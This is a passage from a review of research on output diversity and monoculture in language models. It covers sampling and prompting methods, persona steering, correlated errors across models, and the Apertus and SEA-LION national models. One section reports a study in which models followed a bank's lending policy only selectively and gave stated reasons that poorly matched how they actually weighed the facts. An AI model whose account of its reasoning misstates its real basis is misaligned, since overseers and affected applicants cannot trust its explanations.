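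Since the method relies on following instructions, more capable models should do better at it. Geng and colleagues found this across five sizes of Qwen 3.5, whereas ordinary sampling from the more capable versions tended to give less varied chat answers and images. The method takes about seven model calls for each chat reply. Giving every option the same chance also rules out distributional pluralism, because on a political question, a position held by 2% of people would come up as often as one held by half of them.

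### Bringing the base model back

Peeperkorn and colleagues use the base model as the source of variety. In their method, conformative decoding, the post-trained model first removes unlikely tokens with top-p. A program then scores each remaining token as

γ log *p*(post-trained) + (1 − γ) log *p*(base),

and turns the scores back into probabilities. (They write that a larger γ increases diversity, but in this formula it gives the base model less weight. They used γ = 0.5, where the two readings agree.)

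In the "Time is a" example, top-p leaves "river", "thief" and "weaver". If the base model gives them 30%, 20% and 20%, mixing in its probabilities lowers the share of "river" from 79% to 63%. "Train" can't return, because the post-trained model's cut-off has already excluded it. Mixing the models before the cut-off gave more variety but often produced poor text.

In story writing with five models of 7 to 9 billion weights, the method increased variety for all but Llama 3.1, which had lost the least variety in post-training. Quality, measured automatically, held steady or improved slightly. Peeperkorn and colleagues call the gains modest. A developer has to run two models at once, and outsiders can't use the method on a commercial model whose base version is secret.

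### Asking for a particular viewpoint

Random variety won't reliably produce a particular viewpoint, such as a libertarian's view of compulsory voting. The simplest way to get one is to describe it in the prompt. A company can do this for all its users in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, and a user can do it by asking the model to adopt a persona.

Models usually adopt a persona's manner readily but its views less reliably, so prompting with different personas does not guarantee different views. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on chatbots, reports that models can drift from an assigned role within about eight turns of conversation. In one experiment it describes, four models played Egyptian and American survey respondents, and their answers leaned towards Western views however the researchers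 worded the prompt. The answers matched real ones less well for women, younger people and people with less education. In another experiment, models simulated 277 professional philosophers and agreed with each other on questions that divide the real ones.

Researchers with access to the network can steer it more directly. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations *h*. If a direction *v* in these numbers corresponds to some concept, adding a multiple of it,

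*h* → *h* + *cv*,

should make the concept more prominent in the output. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) tried this with several features of Llama 3.1 that had the description "references to coffee". Strengthening one produced fluent sentences about loving coffee, while strengthening others produced little but repeated words. This experiment steered a model towards a topic, which is easier to check than a viewpoint. A model could mention liberty in every sentence without reasoning as a libertarian would.

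### Following the reasons or matching the conclusions

Steerable pluralism requires a model to take on a perspective faithfully. A model told to lend like a cautious bank might reject the same applicants as the bank, but because of their age rather than their debts. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, looked for this kind of mismatch in reasons. They fitted one statistical model to an organisation's past decisions and another to a language model's decisions, to estimate how much weight the organisation and the language model gave to each fact of a case. They then calculated the cosine similarity between the two sets of weights, which would be −1 for opposite policies.

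Weller and Barkett's first test used 1,000 decisions of the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial, with each case reduced to 45 yes-or-no facts. Without guidance, ten language models scored between −0.21 and 0.84. Weller and Barkett then told the models which facts had been strong, moderate or weak indicators in the court's decisions. Eight of the ten moved closer to the court, though the change was statistically significant for only three. GPT-5.4-nano rose from −0.21 to about 0.70. Models whose weights were closer to the court's also tended to reach its verdicts more often.

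The second test used 1,000 German consumer credit decisions and five language models. The models had similar accuracy, from 44% to 54%, but very different policies: DeepSeek-v3.2 rated 5.5% of applicants as good risks, while GPT-5.4-mini rated 68% as good. An audit that measured only accuracy would miss this difference. When told the bank's policy, all five models moved towards it, but none got above 0.21.

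On average, the models followed the bank in giving more weight to loan length and the state of the applicant's current account. They did not adopt its reliance on sex and marital status, and four of the five gave less weight than before to whether the applicant was a foreign worker. Their stated reasons were a poor guide to how they weighed these factors. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled foreign-worker status as highly important in 57% of cases, although the models' decisions generally gave it less weight than the bank's had.

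The models did not copy the bank's discrimination. Its customers may be glad of this, but it means the models followed the stated policy selectively. Weller and Barkett can't tell whether safety training caused this or whether the models are bad at adopting an unfamiliar policy. Accuracy was near 50% on a balanced set of cases, so the models may have been too poor at the task to follow any policy well. The method also detects only the weights given to listed facts, so a model can match the court closely without reasoning as its judges do.

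### Whether prompting is enough

Because answers in their Hivemind experiments remained very similar under min-p sampling, Jiang and colleagues concluded that "more generalizable solutions are needed at the model training level". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues call this a logical jump in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026). One sampling method's failure is weak evidence about other methods, and Jiang and colleagues did not test whether any change in training would work better. Min-p may also have been a poor choice for the test. An earlier reanalysis by Schaeffer and others examined human ratings of its output, which min-p's own developers had collected, and found no gain in diversity over ordinary sampling.

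Schaeffer and colleagues then tested five rewordings of the prompt "Write a metaphor about" a topic, using 12 topics and 15 models. One added the word "creative", one asked for an original metaphor without clichés, and one asked for inspiration from an unexpected domain. Another told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. The last told the model to work out what most language models would write and then do something else.

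All five increased the measured variety. The poet prompt did the most, raising the average effective rank of a single model's answers from 17 to 29. Effective rank is the effective number of directions in which the answers' embeddings spread out. It can rise because of new vocabulary as well as new ideas, so Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model label the main idea in each answer. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 34% of the answers the labeller could classify. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, but the increase was not statistically significant. The labeller also failed to classify 39 to 45% of the new answers, up from 20%. Those answers may contain unusual ideas or may just be obscurely written.

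The experiment refutes the claim that only training can increase measured variety. It is weaker evidence against the more modest claim that users need a general solution that works without their help. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a company could put such instructions in its system prompt, but an instruction to be startling is better suited to writing metaphors than to giving medical advice. Tests of Soft Preference Learning and Spectrum Tuning show that changes to training can also increase variety, so there is little reason to treat training and prompting as competing approaches.

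None of these results establishes that the added ideas are good or new. Schaeffer and colleagues did not assess quality, and Geng and colleagues relied mainly on language models as judges. Gacha Decoding produced several horror stories in the second person where no other method produced any in 256 attempts, but human writers have long used the second person. To test for novelty, researchers would have to compare the answers with what people have already written.

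### Showing several voices at once

A user who sees only one answer from a chatbot misses the variety across repeated attempts. Ghosh and colleagues propose interfaces that present several personas together. In their mock-up, a sceptic, an optimist, a fact checker and a philosopher answer the same question, and controls set how many personas appear and how much they differ. A designer could place the personas side by side, have them take turns, or show one main answer and offer dissenting ones on request. Drawing on computer games, Ghosh and colleagues suggest that three to five personas may be about as many as people can follow.

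The personas would usually come from one underlying model, so they might differ in tone while sharing the same assumptions. That could be worse than using a single persona, because four personas that agree could make a narrow view look like a consensus. In one study that Ghosh and colleagues review, a group of AI agents shifted people's opinions more than a single agent did, and younger and less educated people were more susceptible. Researchers have mostly evaluated pluralistic systems with automated measures or expert ratings, so there is little evidence about how people would use such an interface over months.

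Defaults are another obstacle. Popular chatbots open with one friendly assistant, and users have to know that other voices are possible before they can ask for them. If most people keep the default, an optional panel will mainly reach those who already wanted a second opinion. A company could make the panel the default, but then someone converting ounces to grams would have to read several responses. It might be more practical to show several voices only for contested questions, though the company would then be deciding which questions are contested.

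## Shared components and shared errors among models

Sampling settings and prompts change one model at a time. When many organisations use models to make decisions, it also matters whether those models fail on the same cases. Researchers call it monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same model, or on models that share components such as training data. The best-known theoretical result about monoculture concerns employers and predates the wide use of language models.

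### Why a better algorithm can leave every employer worse off

If every employer uses the same hiring algorithm, they all make the same mistakes. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that sharing an algorithm can also make employers' decisions worse on average, even when the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces.

In a hypothetical example, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or buy a ranking from a vendor, who sells the same ranking to both. The firms' own rankings are independent of each other. A randomly chosen firm goes first and hires the top candidate on its list. The other firm then hires the highest-ranked remaining candidate on its list.

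Suppose there are three candidates, worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. In a standard model of imperfect ranking, the Mallows model, every pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. Let that factor be 2 for the firms' own rankings and 2.2 for the algorithm, which makes the algorithm slightly more accurate. The average value of a firm's hire is then:

| | Rival ranks for itself | Rival uses the algorithm |
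|---|---|---|
| Firm ranks for itself | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 64.1 | 61.9 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and get 61.9 each. If neither had adopted it, each would have got 62.1.

The loss comes from the second hire. When both firms switch to the algorithm, the average value of the first person hired rises from 71.4 to 73.9, but the average value of the second falls from 52.7 to 50. About half of that fall occurs because the first firm chooses more accurately and leaves weaker candidates behind. The rest occurs because the second firm uses the same ranking instead of an independent one. If the shared ranking wrongly puts the best candidate last, neither firm hires her, whereas an independent ranking might have placed her higher.

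The general proof needs two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about the top candidate, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. A firm must also do better when its rival ranks less accurately. Write *U*(*a*, *b*) for the average value a firm gets from method *a* when its rival uses method *b*, with *A* for the algorithm and *H* for the firm's own human ranking. Now choose the algorithm's accuracy so that a firm facing an algorithmic rival does equally well with either method. The condition about disagreement guarantees that this accuracy is higher than the firms' own. Then

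*U*(*A*, *A*) = *U*(*H*, *A*) < *U*(*H*, *H*),

where the inequality holds because a rival with the algorithm takes better candidates. If the algorithm is a tiny bit more accurate than this, both firms strictly prefer it and both are still worse off.

The harm is small in most worked examples, and about 0.2% in the table above. Kleinberg and Raghavan give an example with a loss of about 4%, but the average candidate in that example is worth nothing to a firm, so the same absolute loss is a larger percentage. In their example with three firms, each gets 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. A much more accurate algorithm makes everyone better off. With a factor of 3 instead of 2.2, two firms that share the algorithm get 65.4 each.

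The conditions don't always hold, either. Under Plackett–Luce, another standard ranking model, it makes no difference whether the two firms share a ranking or use independent ones of equal accuracy. With 15 candidates and certain kinds of random error, the second firm does better with its rival's ranking than with an independent one. Kleinberg and Raghavan left open how large the loss can get, and *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) offers what it calls "a rather reassuring answer" for a closely related hiring market. The 2021 result is best read as a proof that competition won't necessarily prevent a harmful monoculture, but it gives little reason to think typical losses are large.

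### The arithmetic of joint failure

Outside hiring, the worry is often that every model will fail on the same case, leaving nobody to catch the mistake. If two models each err with probability *p*, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

P(both err) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

If two models each fail in 10% of cases and their errors are independent, both fail in 1% of cases. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, both fail in 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 5.5% of cases. If a hospital bought the second model as a backup, it would then fail in 55% of the cases where the first one did, instead of the 10% expected with independent errors.

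Adding more models may not help much if they share a component. Suppose ten models use the same component, which is wrong 10% of the time. In a random half of cases they all copy its output, and in the other half they err independently at the same rate. The errors of any two models then have a correlation of 0.5. All ten fail together in about 5% of cases, compared with 5.5% for any given two. Ten independent models with the same error rate would all fail once in ten billion cases on average.

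### Early tests of shared data and shared models

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested whether systems that share components fail the same people. They divided the observed rate at which every system fails a person by the rate that independence would imply:

*H* = P(all systems fail the person) / (product of the systems' failure rates).

The two models with a correlation of 0.5 would score 5.5, and independent models would score 1. The ratio is meant to separate shared failure from plain inaccuracy, and it had little relation to accuracy in the experiments. But it can't exceed 1/*p* for two models that each have error rate *p*, so two models that each err 10% of the time can score up to 10, while two that each err half the time can score only up to 2.

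To test the effect of shared data, researchers trained small models on tables of personal records. With German credit records, for example, one model predicted whether a person was a good credit risk and another whether the loan was above a certain size. The models learned either from the same people or from different people drawn at random from the same records. Accuracy was about the same either way, but models trained on the same people usually failed the same individuals more often. The paper's abstract describes this effect as reliable, though there were exceptions, and the difference faded as the datasets grew. With census records, shared failure was also greater for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that compared only group averages would have missed most of it.

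Sharing a pretrained model gave mixed results. Bommasani and colleagues trained image models to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, starting some from the pretrained model CLIP and others from random weights. They expected the models without CLIP to have the least in common, but those models failed together the most. Those models may have learned the same quirks because they were trained only on the celebrity photographs, while CLIP's broader training protected against this. If so, the result is still an effect of shared data.

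The way developers adapted the pretrained model also mattered. For images, training only a new final layer on top of CLIP produced more shared failure than fine-tuning all its weights. The same was true for text with RoBERTa, an earlier language model. However, a method that left 99.92% of RoBERTa's weights unchanged produced about as much shared failure as full fine-tuning, so the number of weights two models share does not reliably predict how often they fail together. The text result is less direct than the image result, because the text tasks used unrelated documents, such as film reviews and news articles, and the researchers could compare failures only by the gender the documents mentioned.

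### Agreement on wrong answers

Two accurate models will often agree, however different they are. Suppose two models each get 90% of four-option questions right, independently of each other. Both are right on 81% of the questions and both are wrong on 1%. If they pick wrong options at random, they choose the same one on a third of the questions they both get wrong. They therefore agree on 81.3% of all questions, nearly always because both are right. On questions with a known answer, a high rate of overall agreement is therefore not evidence of shared components.

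For this reason, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, counted how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. They used the published answers of hundreds of language models to multiple-choice exam questions on two leaderboards:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same answer when both are wrong | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
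| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

Each Helm question has three wrong options, so two models that both answer wrongly would pick the same option a third of the time if they chose at random. Most HuggingFace questions have nine wrong options, which lowers that baseline to one ninth. Every pair of models on HuggingFace and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than the baseline.

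The baseline is too low, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If one wrong option attracts 70% of those who err and the other two attract 15% each, two independent test-takers who both err will choose the same wrong answer 0.7² + 2 × 0.15² = 53.5% of the time. Much of the 60% could therefore come from well-written exam questions that would mislead people in the same way. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others.

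Differences between pairs of models are more informative, since every pair faced the same questions. On HuggingFace, agreement on errors was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same architecture, after controlling for the other measured features. On Helm, where architectures were often secret, coming from the same company added 2.2 points. Models with the same architecture often share training data or even starting weights, so the 7.6 points can't all be attributed to network design. On Helm, for example, two of Meta's Llama models gave the same answer on 97% of the questions they both got wrong, because developers had built one from the other's language model.

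On Helm, accuracy mattered more than the company. Agreement on errors was about 13.5 points higher between two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average than between two average models. On HuggingFace the difference was about 5 points. Kim and colleagues conclude that models' errors are converging as the models improve. That may be right, but there are less worrying explanations. The best models get only the hardest questions wrong, and those may have the most tempting wrong answers. If the answer key contains mistakes, the best models will also agree on correct answers that are marked wrong.

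Two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. A customer who bought both as a safeguard would get almost no more protection than from one. Buyers evidently can't identify every shared component from published facts about developers and architectures, so they need to compare the models' errors.

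Shared errors also affect how researchers grade models when they use one model to mark another's answers, because the judge accepts wrong answers that it would have given too. Kim and colleagues found that model judges overrated models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company or family. None of these tests measures values, and two models that make quite different mistakes in chemistry could still give the same opinion on compulsory voting.

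### What shared errors mean for job applicants

Kim and colleagues also had 20 language models score 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, then simulated hiring. In the first simulation, each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had chosen that quarter at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would have received no interview. When the firms used different language models, about 20% received none. Some of those people may have been unsuitable for the job, and random choice ignores suitability, so the comparison exaggerates the harm.

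In the next simulation, each firm filled one vacancy and applicants chose among their offers. Applicants who found jobs did best when every firm used the same model, because the firms all made offers to the same few people first, and those people could take the job they liked most. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of applying to many firms. An applicant who applied to 30 firms was about twice as likely to find a job as one who applied to only one, compared with seven times as likely when firms chose at random.

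The results for firms partly support Kleinberg and Raghavan. Among the arrangements with language models, firms did worst at hiring the best applicants when they all used the same randomly chosen model. They did best when they used the latest models from different companies. Those models shared more errors than models picked at random, but in this case their greater accuracy made up for the loss of diversity.

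These findings complicate the argument in *Algorithmic Pluralism* that people need several paths to an opportunity. If there are 30 vacancies and 60 applicants, 30 people will go without a job whether the firms share a model or not. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that monoculture raises the risk of shutting people out altogether. They are more convinced by the objection that a group of decision-makers using one algorithm has less information than a group using several. Monoculture can still change who goes without a job. With one shared model, the same people may lose out every time they look for work, and a simulation of a single round of hiring can't measure that.

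### Predicting shared errors from ordinary answers

Comparing errors requires questions with known answers. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) asked whether a buyer could instead predict shared errors from how models write. They gave 38 models 100 open-ended requests like those Jiang and colleagues used and collected about 190,000 answers.

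Their measure relies on file compression. A compression program shortens a text by exploiting its patterns. If two texts have patterns in common, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one alone. With *C*(*x*) for the compressed length of text *x*, and *xy* for the two texts joined together, the distance between them is

[*C*(*xy*) − min(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))] / max(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*)).

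If two answers compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and 750 bytes together, the distance is (750 − 400)/500 = 0.7. Some of this distance reflects only which characters each model uses. To isolate the part that depends on the order of the characters, Tieman and Markou scrambled the bytes of every answer, measured the distances again, and kept the part of the original distance that the new distances couldn't predict.

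They then had the same models answer ten sets of questions with known answers, including graduate-level science and competition mathematics, and repeated each question five times. For each pair of models, they calculated how often both gave the same wrong answer, out of all the cases in which at least one was wrong. They corrected this figure for the pair's error rates and for how often the other 36 models agreed on wrong answers to the same questions. Unlike the baseline Kim and colleagues used, this one accounts for some wrong options being more tempting than others. It also removes any mistake that nearly all models share, so the corrected figure measures how much more alike two models' errors are than those of models in general.

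Pairs of models whose writing differed more tended to share fewer errors. Tieman and Markou ranked the 703 pairs on each measure, removed what they could predict from the models' accuracy and from how similar their answers were in meaning, and correlated what was left. A value of −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 would be none. The average partial rank association across the ten sets was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122), which is weak, corresponding to only about 5% of the remaining variation in the rankings. The association was negative in all ten sets, but in six of them its interval included zero.

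Once the researchers controlled for accuracy, they found no clear relationship between models' shared errors and the similarity in meaning of their responses, which is the basis of the Artificial Hivemind results. So two models that both compare time to a river may still make different mistakes in physics.

The compression result depends considerably on the method of analysis. Without the scrambling step, greater distance went with slightly *more* shared error. When the researchers controlled only for accuracy, the association was about −0.14 using accuracy rank but only −0.03 using accuracy itself. They give reasons for their choices, but a replication with new models would be more convincing than further analysis of the same 38.

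The study also can't show that making models write differently would make their errors more independent. Tieman and Markou describe their evidence as observational, and they did not change any model to test the effect. Two models built from the same base may write alike and err alike because of their common origin, and the analysis did not control for developer or base model. A company could make one of them write in short, plain sentences without changing its mistakes. The study did not test whether choosing models that are far apart on the measure improves a group's decisions, but the measure could still help a buyer decide which pairs of models to check first.

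### Models trained on each other's output

Models can also come to share errors after release, because their writing ends up on the web and in later training data. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether training on model-written text degrades a population of models less than a single model. They divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text equally among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small pretrained model and fine-tuned each copy on its share. Each model then wrote continuations of passages from its share. The researchers pooled and shuffled the continuations, divided them equally again, and trained the models on them. They repeated this for ten rounds, measuring how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text.

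A single model trained on all the data did best at first, but its predictions deteriorated quickly, while the 16 models started badly and improved. Averaged over all ten rounds, four models did best for both model families tested. When the researchers used models with 350 million weights instead of 125 million, the single model deteriorated faster and the best number of models rose from 4 to 16. Replacing 10% of the machine-written text with real text in every round helped the single model most, but hardly changed the best number.

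Hodel and West explain this by saying that a model can learn things from another model's text that it can't learn from its own output. A fact that one model has lost may survive in another's writing. The result is somewhat surprising, because they divided the text at random, and Li and colleagues had found that experts trained on random portions of a corpus did not combine well. Small differences between models may help more when the models are trained repeatedly on pooled output than when developers combine them only once.

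The set-up allows another possible explanation, though. With 16 models, each one trains on a sixteenth as much machine-written text per round as a single model would, so each has less bad text to learn from. Hodel and West concluded from further tests that the amount of data can't fully account for the result, but it also plays a role in their own theory. They measure diversity as the effective number of models, which here is just the number of models because each has equal weight, so 16 near-copies would count as 16. The models are also tiny by current standards, and each round's text came from a search for likely continuations, which produces much less varied writing than ordinary sampling. With random sampling, the best number of models changed little, though a temperature of 2 made the more diverse populations much worse.

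Accuracy in predicting Wikipedia is also only an indirect measure of what a population of models knows, because an average score can hide the loss of rare facts. The experiment supports the idea that several models can slow a collapse. It did not test whether they would preserve minority views, since none of the models started with a different view.

### Training several models from one dataset

Several employers may have to rely on models trained on the same records because no other records exist. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies whether a developer can train *k* accurate models on one dataset so that they seldom all fail the same person, and finds that this depends on where the errors come from.

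Some errors come from random choices during training, such as the seed. If a model rejects a qualified applicant in 30% of training runs on the same data, three independent runs will all reject her only 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time. Other errors come from the data. Suppose one in 500 applicants has an unusual but excellent qualification. The probability that a dataset of 1,000 past applicants includes none of them is 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 13.5%. Every model trained on such a dataset may reject these applicants, and training more models with new seeds won't help. With 3,000 past applicants, the probability falls to about 0.25%.

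Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, reducing a particular person's probability of joint failure to γ requires a dataset larger than the usual one by a factor that grows with log(1/γ). This requirement is fairly mild, because each equal increase in the dataset shrinks the probability by the same factor. A developer with enough data for several models can also train each one on a separate portion. If one such model fails a person with probability *q*, then all *t* models fail that person with probability *qᵗ*.

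When more data isn't available, Cohen and colleagues suggest starting from a "replicable" training method, which usually produces the same model from different samples of a population as long as the seed stays the same. Because the sample hardly affects the outcome, most of the remaining errors must depend on the seed, so new seeds can produce models that fail different people. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of joint failure then shrinks exponentially with the number of models, down to a limit set by how replicable the method is. They don't recommend replicability for this purpose alone, because it is a stronger condition than the problem requires.

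These theorems cover yes-or-no classifiers and assume that future cases come from the same population as the training data. Language models rarely meet that assumption. The distinction between the two sources of error still helps explain why Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that changing the seed varied image models' errors less than changing the training data did.

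## Who builds different models, and why most resemble each other

Developers of language models usually have a choice of data, tools and example answers, unlike employers who must share the only available records. Many still choose the same ones because each choice makes sense for the individual developer. Two publicly funded projects, Apertus in Switzerland and SEA-LION in Singapore, set out to build different models. Their documentation is detailed enough to show where they succeeded and where they used the same parts as other developers.

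### Cost, data and benchmarks

Pretraining a model costs the same whether it ends up with a thousand users or a hundred million, which favours developers with large markets. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) puts the main run for the larger Apertus model, which has 70 billion weights, at about 6 million GPU-hours (a GPU is the kind of chip that does most of the computation). It estimates that repeating the run would take 4,096 GPUs about 90 days and use 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity. AI Singapore, the national programme behind SEA-LION, pretrained its first models itself. These had 3 and 7 billion weights, and it has since adapted much larger models that others had pretrained.

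Even a developer who pays for pretraining tends to use much the same text as other developers. Hernández-Cano and colleagues took the unusual step of removing websites whose owners now block AI crawlers, even from crawls made years before the block. This removed about 8% of their English tokens and 4% of their tokens in other languages. Their remaining English web text still consisted of overlapping selections from Common Crawl, two of which used the same program to rate educational value.

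Standard benchmarks then lead developers to select the same data. To choose between datasets, the Apertus team trained small models on candidate mixtures and compared their average scores. Replacing 30% of the mixture with a public dataset called DCLM-Edu raised the average most, from 44.7% to 45.4%, and DCLM-Edu later supplied the English web text for the last fifth of pretraining. Another team running the same tests on the same candidates would probably have chosen it too. The tests mostly measure knowledge and reasoning, so a dataset would not score higher for containing a wider range of opinions.

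Unusual choices can also lower a model's test scores. In a trial with the smaller Apertus model, removing post-training data that lacked a permissive licence cut the score on one version of MMLU, a widely quoted test of knowledge, from 54% to 39%. A public project could accept that drop, but a company whose customers compare published scores has much less reason to do so.

A benchmark can reward difference, though. AI Singapore's SEA-HELM tests models in Southeast Asian languages, and native speakers help plan and build each dataset, according to *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026). Its ranking gave Alibaba Cloud, part of a large Chinese company, a commercial reason to care about languages such as Tamil. In *Alibaba Qwen powers AI Singapore latest LLM*, the company advertises that a SEA-LION model built on its Qwen came first on SEA-HELM among open models with fewer than 200 billion weights.

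### Learning from the same teachers

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher", which is usually larger. For SEA-LION v4.8, released in September 2026, the student wrote an answer and the teacher assigned probabilities to the possible tokens at each position. Training then reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' probabilities. Preference training uses the same measure to keep a model close to its reference model.

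Suppose two developers have models that support compulsory voting in 80% and 40% of their answers, and both train their models to imitate the same teacher model, which supports it in 60%. If this distillation succeeds fully, both students will support it in 60% of their answers. Each student's answers still vary, but the students no longer differ in how often they support compulsory voting, even though neither developer has seen the other's model. Less successful training may also make each student's answers less varied, because it may penalize a student only slightly for dropping one of its teacher's answers.

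AI Singapore built SEA-LION v4.8 on a base model from NVIDIA and distilled it from Nemotron 3 Ultra, an NVIDIA model with 550 billion weights. It then merged its models' weights with those of NVIDIA's post-trained models. Both the distillation and the merging make the resulting models more like NVIDIA's.

Apertus's preference training used candidate answers from five Llama and Qwen models as well as its own, and Hernández-Cano and colleagues describe the outside answers as typically better. They also filtered names such as "OpenAI" and "Anthropic" out of the post-training data, partly to keep Apertus from picking up other models' style. Removing names may not be enough, since Liu and colleagues found that models trained on another model's answers acquired its political leanings, even when the answers were to maths problems.

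### The appeal of safe defaults

A company that sells one assistant to everyone has reason to avoid answers that please some customers and offend others. The Apertus team's survey of 163 Swiss residents gives some idea of which principles are unlikely to offend. It asked how far chatbots should follow eleven principles written for Apertus. Among those who passed an attention check, 91% said a chatbot should always follow the principle about preventing harm, and 87% said the same about using verified facts and sound reasoning. Only 61% said so about supporting fair group decisions, the principle most obviously linked to Swiss traditions of consensus.

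So agreement was strongest on principles that any cautious company would adopt anyway. But the survey measured opinions rather than purchases, and few people opposed any of the principles.

### Apertus and SEA-LION compared

The universities ETH Zurich and EPFL developed Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released it in September 2025. The table compares the larger versions of Apertus and SEA-LION v4.8. A tokenizer is a program that divides text into tokens.

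| | Apertus, 70 billion weights | SEA-LION v4.8, 120 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random weights | NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super |
| Text the project trained on before post-training | 15 trillion tokens | 33.5 billion tokens |
| Languages in that text | 1,811, with about 40% of the text not in English | English, at least 11 Southeast Asian languages and a few others |
| Computation for that training | About 6 million GPU-hours | About 6,000 GPU-hours |
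| Tokenizer | Adapted from Mistral's | Nemotron's, unchanged |
| Outside models used in post-training | Llama and Qwen | Nemotron |

Apertus was pretrained in Switzerland, but its larger version did worse on questions about the country than Llama 3.3, an American model of the same size. On SwitzerlandQA, a test in English and the four national languages, the post-trained Apertus scored 67.2% and Llama 3.3 scored 74.3%.

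Apertus did better with Romansh, a national language with about 60,000 speakers. Hernández-Cano and colleagues scored translations from 0 to 100 by how closely they matched a reference. Apertus scored 37.3 and Llama 28.0 when translating from one written variety of Romansh into German, and 15.2 and 11.9 when translating from German into that variety. Some of this advantage may come from the roughly 46,000 Romansh examples in post-training, which a developer could use to train any open base model.

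SEA-LION has changed base models several times. TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reported that a new version was made by training Qwen3-32B on another 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text. Alibaba had already trained that model on 36 trillion tokens, so the addition was less than 0.3% of the total. AI Singapore uses several suppliers, so "switches" overstates the change. *OpenSeal* (2026) describes another version from the same generation, made by training Google's Gemma on about 500 billion more tokens. Version 4.5, released in May 2026, used newer Qwen and Gemma models, and version 4.8 uses Nemotron 3. Thian's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* also lists a variant built on Apertus.

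The adaptation to Nemotron raised the larger model's overall SEA-HELM score from 49.3 to 63.4. Its Burmese score rose from 5.0 to 31.4 and its Tamil score from 21.8 to 56.4. Its cultural scores rose in all seven languages. In Filipino, where part of the test requires an appropriate response to an everyday situation in the Philippines, the cultural score rose from 53 to 72.

The smaller model, with 30 billion weights, had mixed results. Its average cultural score across the seven languages was 38.8, above the 34.4 of the post-trained version of its NVIDIA base but below the 39.8 of the newer NVIDIA model merged into it. In Thai it scored 49.0, while the newer model alone scored 65.6.

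The base model also limits the effect of added training text. Nemotron's tokenizer splits Khmer, Lao and Tamil into about five times as many tokens as an earlier SEA-LION tokenizer, so a given number of training tokens contains much less text in those languages. AI Singapore kept Nemotron's tokenizer because replacing it would have required changing the pretrained weights.

### What a national model adds when its base is shared

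SEA-LION clearly adds ability in languages that its base model handled badly, but whether it adds different values is harder to tell. In Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2*, William Tjhi of AI Singapore argues that global models reflect the worldviews of the American West Coast and China. Training such a model on more regional text may leave much of that worldview in place. Christian and colleagues found that differences between Llama and Gemma persisted even after identical preference training. A national model may also share its base's errors with every other product built on that base.

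AI Singapore has addressed values most directly in its safety tools. It trained SEA-Guard, a separate model that screens for harmful content, to recognise harm from a Southeast Asian point of view. Mark Pereira of AI Singapore told Thian that some values in the region may differ from those of models made by large technology companies.

AI Singapore's most lasting contribution may be its datasets, its benchmark and its network of native speakers, which it has kept while moving between base models from Meta, Google, Alibaba and NVIDIA. This makes it less dependent on any one company. But with each move, its model inherits a different set of opinions from the new base, which staff have to find and correct.

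### Open weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, others can build variants without paying for pretraining. Apertus's licence permits commercial use. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* describes a version of the smaller Apertus model that a local company fine-tuned for the canton's government. CSCS (2026) reports that researchers used Apertus as one of the bases for a family of medical models, and that a news outlet in Basel uses it to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts.

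None of these variants is a new base. CSCS also counts 16 compact models in the Apertus Mini suite, all smaller or compressed relatives of the same project's work. Counts of downloads or derivatives therefore measure how widely people use a base, and a high count can occur with very little variety among bases. If a region has 100 assistants, with 70 built on one open base, 20 on a second and 10 on a third, the effective number of bases is about 2.2.

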